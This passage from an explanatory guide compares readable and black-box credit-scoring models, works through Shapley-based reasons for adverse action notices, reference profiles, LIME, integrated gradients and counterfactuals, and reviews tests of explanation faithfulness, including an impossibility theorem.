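Images and free text are the clearest difficulty for readable models. A single pixel has no meaning, so a curve for each pixel would not explain a decision. Rudin argues that designers can build some readability into image models, for example by having them compare a new case with known ones. A lender can also use a black box to extract named facts from a document, such as monthly income, and give those facts to a readable model. The black box can still misread the document, but staff can check an income figure against a payslip.

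Another objection is that some "readable" models are too big to read. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". The loan data that Schwartz and colleagues used had 87 features, which form 3,741 possible pairs. One paired term in their model seemed to imply that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. The term only adjusts the sum of two curves, so the full score may still have made sense, but a reader would have to combine three plots to find out. For these data, a smaller model would solve the problem with little loss of accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues found that ten features predicted about as well as all 87, and that adding nine paired terms improved their measure of accuracy by 0.4% at most.

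Overlapping features can also make a readable model misleading about causes. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated artificial data in which some features closely tracked others, then fitted two additive models that differed in one of their three features. The average errors were nearly the same, 0.528 and 0.539, but the models attributed the outcome to different causes. Each model showed exactly how it calculated its predictions, which is what the law on refusal notices requires, but neither was reliable evidence of why the outcome occurred. A lender should therefore not tell an applicant that changing a feature will make her a safer borrower just because the model's curve for that feature slopes that way.

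### How large the accuracy gap is

The usual measure of accuracy in credit scoring is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.715, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, had 0.750. This gap of 0.035 is in line with a 2015 benchmark, which Kanziga and colleagues cite as finding a gap of 0.03 to 0.05 for models that combine many predictors.

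TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, had the best result, 0.764. Its makers train this neural network in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, and it then takes the lender's past loans as input when it scores a new one. It is probably harder to explain than boosted trees, because each prediction depends on that training as well as on the lender's own records.

These averages hide large differences. With only 750 loans, CatBoost's boosted trees scored 0.677, barely above logistic regression's 0.673. When only one loan in 400 defaulted, CatBoost scored slightly below logistic regression, although TabPFN-3 stayed ahead of both. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 sets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. A lender would have to correct this before using the model's probabilities to set prices or reserves.

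The study included no additive models, and its logistic regression gave each numerical feature a straight-line effect. A scorecard that divides features into bands can approximate a curved effect, so a well-built readable model would probably lose less than 0.035.

Tests that include additive models tend to support this. Schwartz and colleagues trained models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans from the same American lending platform. Logistic regression scored 0.665, the boosted-tree program XGBoost 0.669 and the explainable boosting machine 0.674. They did not tune the models extensively, so XGBoost might have done better with more tuning. In heart-disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine and 0.8439 for CatBoost. But in *Evaluating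 Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900.

Simpler readable models can perform badly on complex data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset logistic regression scored 0.701, close to XGBoost's 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224 and a decision tree 0.448, while XGBoost scored 0.638.

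The general benchmark *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess. It rated a tuned explainable boosting machine 1292 and the boosted-tree program LightGBM 1532, which implies that the readable model would beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that by November 2026 tabular foundation models led this benchmark, with TabPFN-3.5 far ahead of TabPFN-3. The best black boxes are therefore improving quickly, though it is unclear how much of this improvement carries over to credit.

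Readable models may lose less accuracy than black boxes when new cases differ from the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested models on those regions. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This is encouraging for a lender entering a new market, but the researchers were testing their own design on numerical predictions. The model also includes a term for every pair of features, so few people could read it.

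### What a small gain is worth

A higher AUC helps a lender only if it changes who gets a loan. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1,000 of them would default, and the lender accepts the 8,000 with the best scores. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.715 the lender accepts about 556 future defaulters, and with 0.750 about 505. If each default costs $5,000, the better model saves about $255,000, or $32 per loan. Schwartz and colleagues found a gap of 0.005 in favour of the readable model, which here would prevent about seven defaults and save about $36,000.

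For a small lender, checking and explaining a black box could easily cost more than the lender gains from using it. A lender with millions of applicants might gain far more than it spends. Banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold could also benefit. Schwartz and colleagues cite an estimate that machine learning could reduce that capital by 12.4% to 17%, provided the supervisor approves the model.

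### A decision rule

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, then trying additive ones, then complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. For a fair comparison, a lender should give every model the same features and similar tuning effort, and test them all on loans made after the training period.

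If the black box performs much better, the lender should first find out why. The cause may be a feature that reveals the outcome, such as a collections code entered after the default, or a missing interaction between two features, which an additive model could include.

| Decision and data | Measured gap in AUC | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, such as who receives a leaflet | Any | The most accurate model, with ordinary testing |
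| High stakes, table of named features | Under 0.01 | A scorecard, short tree or additive model |
| High stakes, table of named features | 0.01 or more, and worth more than the extra checking | Boosted trees with monotonic constraints, if they recover most of the gap |
| High stakes, table of named features | Still large after constraints | An unconstrained black box only if its stated reasons pass testing, otherwise the best readable model |
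| High stakes, images or free text | Often no readable model to compare | A black box to extract facts that staff can check, and a readable model to decide |

The 0.01 threshold is the difference Baesens and colleagues treat as practically negligible. In the example above, it amounts to about 15 defaults per 10,000 applicants, so a very large lender may want a lower threshold. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that supervisors may have to accept some loss of explainability in exchange for better performance. A lender that chooses the black box should therefore keep the readable model's test results to show how much performance it gained.

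## Working out the reasons for one decision

A lender that bases a refusal on a black-box model's score needs a rule for dividing that score among the applicant's features. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose such a rule for adverse action notices. They worked at the American bank Wells Fargo. In outline, the lender should:

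1. Group the model's features into factors that an applicant would recognise.
2. Choose a reference profile, usually an approved applicant, to compare her with.
3. Compute how much each factor contributes to the gap between her score and the reference profile's.
4. Rank the contributions and keep the largest, ignoring any that counted in her favour.
5. Write a specific sentence for each one.

### Grouping features into factors

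Nair and colleagues tried this on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. Their model, a neural network with monotonic constraints, used ten features and refused anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. For one refused applicant, with a predicted probability of 86%, the features that individually contributed most to the log-odds were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85), the total amount past due (1.71), the age of her credit history (1.57) and the number of accounts that were even later (0.98). If the bank had sent her those four reasons, three would have described the same missed payments.

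The researchers then merged the ten features into five factors. Late payments now contributed 4.48 and the age of her credit history 1.79, so she would get two distinct reasons. Balances and utilisation counted slightly in her favour.

Overlapping features cause a subtler problem in another applicant's case. She had made three credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see her credit report) in 12 months, which contributed 1.01, and four credit card inquiries in 24 months, which contributed only 0.19. Nair and colleagues suspect this split may be accidental. When two features carry nearly the same information, training can put most of the weight on either one. Treated as a single factor, inquiries contributed 1.17.

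Grouping related values also keeps the calculation realistic. To find a factor's contribution, the lender scores records that combine some of the applicant's values with some of the reference profile's. Switching her balance but not her utilisation, for example, would produce an impossible record, and the model's score for it may be meaningless.

Sudjianto and Burakov warn that adding up the separate contributions of a group's features can give a different answer from switching the group as a whole. The lender must therefore switch the whole group, not run standard software on each feature and total the results. For the applicant with the late payments, the three separate figures add up to 4.55, slightly more than the group's 4.48.

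A group can also be too broad for a notice. If "revolving credit" (credit cards and similar accounts) ranks highest, the lender still has to check whether the applicant's balance, her limit or the ratio between them differs from the reference profile's.

### The Shapley value

In an additive model, a factor's contribution is the applicant's points for that factor minus the reference profile's points. When the effect of utilisation depends on the length of the credit file, utilisation's contribution can't be calculated this way, because the result depends on which file length the lender uses.

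The solution is to try every order. The lender starts with the reference profile's record and replaces its values with the applicant's, one factor at a time, scoring the record after each replacement. The change in score when a factor enters is its contribution in that order. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all possible orders:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

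Here φₖ is the Shapley value of factor k, and n is the number of factors. The sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out k, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have entered, so the second bracket is the change in score when k joins them. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. There are |S|! ways to arrange the factors before k and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

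The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide winnings among a group of players, and proved that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. Two of these conditions are useful to a lender. The contributions must add up to the whole gap in score, and a factor that never changes the score must get a contribution of zero.

The formula does not specify which values the model should receive for factors that have not yet entered. Baseline Shapley, which Nair and colleagues adapted from a 2020 paper by Sundararajan and Najmi, uses the reference profile's values. The popular SHAP method, from 2017, averages the model's output over other people's values. In one version of SHAP, these are people who resemble the applicant on the factors already entered. This version can assign some responsibility to a factor the model never used, because that factor is correlated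 with one it did use. A lender that must give reasons only from the factors it scored should therefore avoid this version.

Baseline Shapley also takes little computation for a modest number of factors. Each factor takes either the applicant's value or the reference profile's, so the lender scores 2ⁿ records for n factors. That is 64 records for six factors and about a million for 20, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. They recommend working in log-odds, where the model's structure is usually simpler. The same calculation on probabilities can give different shares.

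### Two factors that matter only together

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) chose the Wells Fargo procedure as a case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* because it came from industry and the bank had applied for a patent on it. One of their examples shows what averaging over orders does to a joint effect.

A refused applicant differs from the reference profile in four factors. Late payments (delinquency) add 3 to her log-odds of default and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her record. Her short credit history and high utilisation together add 4, but only when both are present. In total, her log-odds are 9.5 higher than the reference profile's.

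Four factors can enter in 24 orders. Delinquency adds 3 in every one of them and inquiries add 2.5, so those are their Shapley values. For the other two, all that matters is which enters first. Suppose the order is delinquency, short history, high utilisation, inquiries. The successive changes are 3, 0, 4 and 2.5, because the short history does nothing until the high utilisation joins it. If those two swap places, high utilisation adds 0 and the short history adds 4. Every order has a twin of this kind, so the 24 orders divide evenly:

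| Which of the two enters first | Number of orders | Short history adds | High utilisation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Average over all orders | 24 | 2 | 2 |

The formula gives the same result. High utilisation changes the score only if the short history is already in S. Four sets qualify: the short history alone, with delinquency, with inquiries, or with both. Their weights are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2, so the result is half of 4, or 2.

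The ranking is therefore delinquency at 3, inquiries at 2.5, and short history and high utilisation at 2 each. A notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Now suppose that the applicant's total is 2.0 in log-odds and that the lender's cutoff is −1.39, a 20% chance of default. The next table shows what happens if she corrects one factor and leaves the rest alone. (The effects are unrealistically large, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

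| Factor corrected | Log-odds | Chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 88% | Refused |
| Delinquency | −1.0 | 27% | Refused |
| Inquiries | −0.5 | 38% | Refused |
| High utilisation | −2.0 | 12% | Approved |
| Short history | −2.0 | 12% | Approved |

Correcting either reason in the notice would still leave her refused, but correcting her utilisation, which the notice omits, would get her the loan. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilisation figure were wrong, she would have no reason to check it.

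The obvious alternative, ranking factors by how much the score falls when each one alone is corrected, can miscount joint effects. Here the falls are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which add up to 13.5 although the gap is 9.5, because this method counts the joint effect twice. It can also miss a joint effect entirely. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if an applicant has either a short history or high utilisation, and she has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets 0 and the reasons omit the penalty. The Shapley calculation gives each factor 2.

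Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither ranking is right in general. Shapley shares are better if a "principal reason" is a factor with a large share of responsibility for the gap. If the notice is meant to show the applicant which corrections would help her most, ranking by single corrections is also well justified. The CFPB doesn't settle the choice in its comments, where it asks creditors to name factors but not to measure them.

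In practice a lender can calculate both rankings, because it has already scored the records in which only one factor is corrected. When the rankings disagree, the lender should list more reasons. A notice can give more than two, and with four this applicant would learn about her utilisation. If the list still can't hold every factor, the rankings may lead to different choices, and the lender should then include any factor whose correction alone would have reversed the decision.

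### Choosing the reference profile

The comments on Regulation B describe two methods for choosing reasons. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the refused applicant scored furthest below the average for a comparison group. The first method uses applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the second uses all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

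Even with a readable scorecard, the two groups can give different reasons. Take the applicant in the invented scorecard, and suppose the averages are as follows (higher points mean more risk):

| Factor | Her points | Average, barely approved | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Late payment | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
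| Short history | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

She was refused almost entirely because of the late payment when compared with people who were barely approved, but her utilisation is nearly as important when she is compared with all applicants. Either list of reasons would satisfy the comments.

For an additive model, baseline Shapley gives exactly these differences once the lender averages its results over the same group. The comments' two methods don't apply directly to a black-box model, which has no points for each factor, but baseline Shapley extends them naturally. The comments don't mention baseline Shapley, so a lender that uses it should be ready to show that its results are similar enough.

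Nair and colleagues list possible reference profiles, including one with the best value on every feature, one with the median values, and the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant. Their example uses a very safe profile, with a 1.6% chance of default when the cutoff is 25%. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cutoff, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. If she is compared with an exceptionally safe borrower, the reasons she gets may also apply to most approved applicants.

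Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much the choice of reference profiles matters near the cutoff. They simulated credit records with known true risk, trained boosted trees on them and set the cutoff to refuse the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs they explained 400 refusals, using six factors and 50 reference profiles per applicant. They compared two ways of choosing the 50 from approved applicants within 0.3 log-odds of the cutoff: at random, or by similarity to the refused applicant, meaning how often the two ended up at the same endpoints of the model's trees.

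One refused applicant had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit:

| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Contribution of delinquency | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
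| Total gap, with three smaller factors | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Her record and the model were the same in both comparisons. The random references used as much of their credit limits as she did, so utilisation could not explain why they passed and she didn't. The similar references had all paid late too, so delinquency explained less of the gap and revolving credit ranked first.

The researchers picked this case because it showed the largest shift of its kind. Across the simulation, the leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. It moved from delinquency to revolving credit for 11% and in the opposite direction for 5%, with other changes making up the rest. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. When the researchers replaced the trained model with the true risk and kept the references fixed, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants.

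The random group is closer to the comments, which describe applicants at or slightly above the passing score and don't require them to resemble the person refused. A lender that uses only similar applicants would have to argue that its results are substantially similar, which is difficult if a third of the leading reasons change. Similar references can also hide a serious fault that everyone in the group shares. In the simulation, learning about this applicant's late payments raised her true log-odds of default by 2.01 given the rest of her record, and learning about her revolving credit raised them by 1.05, but late payments ranked second with the similar references. The argument for similar references is that they come closer to showing what separates her from people like her who were approved, which may be more useful to her when she next applies.

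A lender should choose its reference group before it sees the refusals and use the same rule for everyone. Otherwise staff could pick, case by case, the comparison that gives the least embarrassing reason. Small lenders also face a shortage of reference records. In a public set of about 9,400 real home-equity credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov found only 45 to 76 reference records in the band near the cutoff. With so few, a lender should check whether the top reasons stay the same when it draws a different sample.

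File age was the second-largest reason for this applicant's refusal when she was compared with the random references, even though her oldest account was more than 24 years old. This happened because the researchers had deliberately built a rule into the simulated world that made young files less risky for people who used much of their credit. A real lender in this position might have to tell her that the length of her credit history counted against her, however odd that reason looked. A monotonic constraint on file age would largely prevent this, but it would make the model somewhat less accurate if the effect were real.

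### LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from 2016. It creates many slightly altered copies of one case, scores them with the model and fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME works with any model and suits a developer who wants a quick look at which words or image patches affect one output.

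LIME is a weak basis for an adverse action notice. Nair and colleagues object that a linear model fitted around the refused applicant gives little information about approved applicants if they are far away and the original model is nonlinear in between. In the four-factor example, copies that each differed from the applicant in one factor would give coefficients of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, with the same double counting as before. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same refusal can produce different reasons.

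Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, is for neural networks and other models whose score changes smoothly. It moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and measures at each step how steeply the score rises with each feature. A feature's contribution is its average slope along the line multiplied by the change in its value. As with baseline Shapley, the contributions add up to the difference between the two inputs' scores. A neural network can compute the slopes for all features in one pass at each step, so the method is practical for images and documents with thousands of features. It doesn't work for boosted trees, whose scores jump at certain feature values and are flat in between.

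Integrated gradients and Shapley values both account for the whole gap, but they can divide it differently. Let history and utilisation each run from 0 at the reference profile to 1 for the applicant, and let their joint effect be 4 × history × utilisation. Both methods then give each feature 2. If the effect is instead 4 × history × utilisation², Shapley still gives each feature 2, because it uses only the values of the effect where each feature is 0 or 1. Integrated gradients also depends on how the effect changes between those values, and gives utilisation 2.67 and history 1.33. Under integrated gradients, utilisation would now rank above inquiries, which have 2.5, so a notice with two reasons would include utilisation.

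A lender produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for the record closest to the applicant's that the model would approve and reporting how the two differ. The result depends on how the lender measures closeness, for instance on whether paying off $1,000 counts as a bigger change than waiting a year. Usually the search should vary only things the applicant can change. Nair and colleagues note that the approval boundary is an estimate, so the smallest sufficient change is uncertain.

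Models whose scores change in steps make this harder. The nearest approved record may lie just across a step, so that an applicant is refused at 81% utilisation but approved at 80%. Nair and colleagues argue that no lender can justify such a jump to an applicant, and they prefer models whose scores change continuously. Applied strictly, their argument would rule out most scorecards as well as boosted trees, though each step may be small in a model with hundreds of trees.

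Counterfactuals suit an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but they can't replace the list of reasons. Suppose the lender in the four-factor example used the nearest approved record as the reference profile, and that record differed from the applicant's only in utilisation. Utilisation would then get the whole contribution of 4, and delinquency and inquiries would get 0, although they added 5.5 to her log-odds. A notice based on that comparison would leave out reasons that the lender is probably obliged to give. Counterfactuals also reveal where the model's cutoff lies, which matters if many people collect them.

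### A notice and a counterfactual for one applicant

Suppose the applicant in the four-factor example has two accounts past due, six recent inquiries, a two-year credit history and $8,500 owed on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. The notice below gives all four reasons in the order of their Shapley values. Its headings come from Form C-1 in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains sample notices that satisfy the federal rule if creditors use them properly. A real notice would also need the statutory wording and any credit-score disclosure.

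> **Statement of Credit Denial, Termination or Change**
>
> Description of Account, Transaction, or Requested Credit: personal loan of $5,000
>
> Description of Action Taken: application refused
>
> Principal Reason(s) for Credit Denial:
>
> - Accounts past due
> - Number of recent inquiries on your credit report
> - Share of your credit card limits in use
> - Length of your credit history

The lender could stop there, but including the values would help her to spot a mistake.

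For the counterfactual, the lender lowers her balance, lets the model recalculate every feature that depends on it, and scores the complete record again. Suppose the joint penalty disappears once she uses 30% of her limit or less. Her log-odds fall to −2.0, below the cutoff of −1.39, and the lender can write:

> You owed $8,500 on credit cards with a combined limit of $10,000. If you had owed $3,000 or less, and everything else in your application and credit report had been the same, we would have approved your loan. If the $8,500 is wrong, please tell us and we will check it. We can't promise to approve a later application, because your record and our scoring may change.

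## Testing whether the stated reasons are true

When a refusal comes from a black-box model, nobody has a list of the true reasons to check the notice against. A lender can still test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, by changing the applicant's record, the random numbers or the explanation method and seeing whether the results support the stated reasons.

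### Undoing the stated reasons

The first test is to replace the factors named in the notice with the reference profile's values in the refused applicant's record, then score the record again. If the score barely falls, the notice lists the wrong factors. In the four-factor example, replacing late payments and inquiries lowers the log-odds of default from 2.0 to −3.5, which is a 3% chance, so a notice with those two reasons passes.

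A fall in the score is, on its own, weak evidence for the stated reasons, because replacing almost any bad value with a good one lowers the score. Replacing the named factors should lower it more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen factors, and more than replacing factors closely correlated with the named ones.

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, applied both comparisons to tools that lenders can buy. The non-profit research organisation FinRegLab ran the study with Stanford researchers. They used credit bureau records of about 650,000 Americans who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012, and trained four models to predict serious payment problems within two years. Two were simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used all 652 features.

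The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose chance of default was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, and treated them as refused. Five companies each named the four features that had counted most against each applicant. The researchers added four versions of their own, using free SHAP and LIME software. They checked the answers in two ways:

- They moved the four features in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell.
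- They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on those four features and checked whether the model would refuse that person too.

The tools that did well on both simple and complex models all used SHAP values and picked the features with the largest contributions towards default. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size and ignored their sign, did well on the simple models but poorly on the complex ones. Ignoring the sign is a basic mistake, because a feature that counted strongly in the applicant's favour can then appear as a reason for refusing her. Some tools did no better than picking features at random.

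Even the best tools looked weaker when the researchers changed features than when they checked neighbours, the people who matched on the same four features. A model with 652 features gives each one little weight, so changing four moved the prediction only modestly, but the model would have refused most of the neighbours. The neighbour check is more lenient because people who match on four features tend to match on related ones. A tool could therefore pass it by naming a stand-in for the feature the model used, which would not satisfy the American rule that reasons must come from the factors actually scored. A lender can avoid most of this problem by replacing whole groups of related features.

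The study has other limits. The researchers built their models with less care than a lender would. They did not know the true reasons either, so they could only compare the tools with each other and with the two benchmarks.

### Running the explanation again

The second test is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds and count how often the top reasons change. Some explanation software draws random samples, and the seed is the number that determines which ones. If the reasons change while the model and the applicant stay the same, they partly reflect chance, and the lender should increase the sample until they stop changing. Baseline Shapley has no such randomness if it uses one fixed reference profile and scores every combination of features.

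Retraining the model makes the test harder. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan from 2005, about 22% of which defaulted the following month. They trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings and different seeds. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, they ranked the 79 features by total absolute SHAP value across all accounts.

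They measured agreement between the 100 rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common:

W = 12S / [m² (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of models and n the number of features. S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's rank total across all the models and the average of those totals. The result was 0.9775, which looks like near-perfect stability.

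However, W covers all 79 features, and some ranked at or near the bottom in every model. A payment delay of eight months in April, for instance, came last in all 100. The top of the list was less stable. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and a two-month payment delay in September was always in the top three. But the amount paid in September, usually fourth, dropped out of the top four in 22 models. Features in the middle varied much more in rank. One that recorded the use of revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

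These rankings describe all accounts together, and the study covers one dataset and one type of model. Averaging over thousands of accounts smooths out differences, so the reasons for a single refusal could well change more often. A lender should therefore explain the same few hundred refusals with both the old and the retrained model, and report how often the leading reason changed and how often the set of four reasons changed.

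Changing the type of model has a larger effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) covers 93,510 comparisons, on 20 datasets, between models that made the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the three features with the largest SHAP values, and in 8.0% they shared none of the three. On census data, sex was sometimes among the top three for a logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor checking for discrimination might flag one model and not the other.

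A change of reasons after retraining does not make the earlier notice false. The notice has to describe the model that made the decision, and a different model may have reached the same result for different reasons. Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender uses an unstable feature in explanations to customers. But an American lender cannot omit the feature if it was a principal reason for the decision, because the comments on Regulation B forbid that. If the reasons change with every retraining, the lender's remedies are to group overlapping features or to choose a more stable model.

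### Comparing methods

The third test is to explain the same refusals with another method. Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that the data scientists they interviewed said they often saw explanation methods disagree in their daily work and had no efficient way to understand why. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

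Later work attributes much of this disagreement to the methods measuring different things. According to *GRANITE* (2026), two methods of the same general kind can disagree because they fill in missing features differently or because they divide joint effects differently. The previous section gave an example of each, in the choice of reference profile and in the gap between Shapley values and integrated gradients. Before a lender treats a disagreement as real, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, such as log-odds, and use the same feature groups, the same reference data and the same way of filling in missing features. The lender should also rerun each method with a larger sample to see how much of the difference is sampling error.

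The FinRegLab study supports grouping related features. Past mortgage delinquency might be the main reason in a logistic regression, while a complex model has separate features for delays of 30, 60 and 90 days, and two good tools may pick different ones. When Blattner and colleagues grouped related features, most disagreements between the good tools disappeared.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Two methods that use the same unsuitable reference profile can give the same unsuitable reasons. Blattner and colleagues suggest that the weaker tools in their study struggled in similar ways, so a lender with two poor tools might be wrongly reassured when they agree.

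### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

The replacement test can produce conflicting results even when the lender runs it correctly, because researchers have several ways to turn it into a number. Shanklin and colleagues compare three:

Infidelity = E[ (Σ φₖIₖ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Here x is the applicant's record, s is the model's score and φₖ is the contribution the explanation assigns to factor k. I is a change to the record, Iₖ is its size for factor k, and E is the average over many such changes. R is the set of factors in the notice. In credit, removing a factor means setting it to its value in the reference profile, and keeping only R means setting every other factor to its value in that profile.

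Infidelity measures how badly the contributions predict the change in score when the record changes. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only the stated reasons are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the stated reasons are removed, so higher is better.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four yes-or-no features that gives a certain case a score of 20. Replacing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three explanations of that score, each of which names the two features with its largest contributions:

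| Contributions of features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The measures conflict most clearly in the second and third rows, where features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency but features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score, because the features have joint effects and each measure tests a different combination of them.

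Ordinary credit decisions can produce the same conflict. In the four-factor example, late payments and inquiries are the better pair on sufficiency, because the score falls by only 4 when just those two factors are kept, compared with 6.5 for late payments and utilisation. Late payments and utilisation are the better pair on comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the score by 7, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries.

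Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single correct measure can settle such conflicts, because "these are the reasons" can mean several things, such as that the score depends on these factors or that they are enough to produce it. The lender has to choose the meaning that suits the notice and defend the choice. They also show that picking the factors with the largest baseline Shapley contributions is mathematically the same as maximising one particular faithfulness score. A lender that tested its Shapley reasons with that score would always pass, so it needs to test them with a different measure.

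Six factors allow only 15 possible lists of four reasons. The lender can calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness for all 15 from the 64 records it already scored to get the Shapley values. It can then report both measures and have someone review the refusals where the chosen list does badly on either.

### What the impossibility result proves

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the most popular methods can be no better than guessing at predicting the effect of such a change.

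A model with one feature shows the main idea. Suppose the applicant uses 85% of her credit limit, the reference profile uses 30%, and her log-odds are 0.8 higher. Utilisation then gets a contribution of 0.8, which depends only on the scores at 30% and 85%. The contribution would be the same whether the model's curve was rising, flat or falling just below 85%. If the curve is flat there, paying off a little of her balance won't change her score.

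The theorem covers methods with two properties. The contributions must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of the reference data, and in an additive model each feature's contribution must depend only on its own curve. SHAP, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley all have these properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a method can assign utilisation the same contribution in two models, even if near the applicant one model's score rises with utilisation and the other's falls. The same is true of any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, and of any contribution. Somebody who sees only the contribution therefore cannot be sure of telling the two behaviours apart more reliably than by tossing a coin.

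The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own, and some of the reference data lie outside that range.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any way near the applicant and in a different way elsewhere. Neural networks usually are, but linear models are not, and the methods explain linear models correctly.

The second assumption fails under a monotonic constraint. If the lender has constrained the model so that predicted risk never falls as utilisation rises, the lender knows the direction of the effect without looking at any contribution. It still doesn't know whether a small change in utilisation would make any difference.

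The theorem does not show that the contributions wrongly divide the gap between the applicant and the reference profile. It also covers every model that a flexible method could produce, and training might produce easier cases. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They used the explanation methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include boosted trees, which lenders use more often than neural networks.

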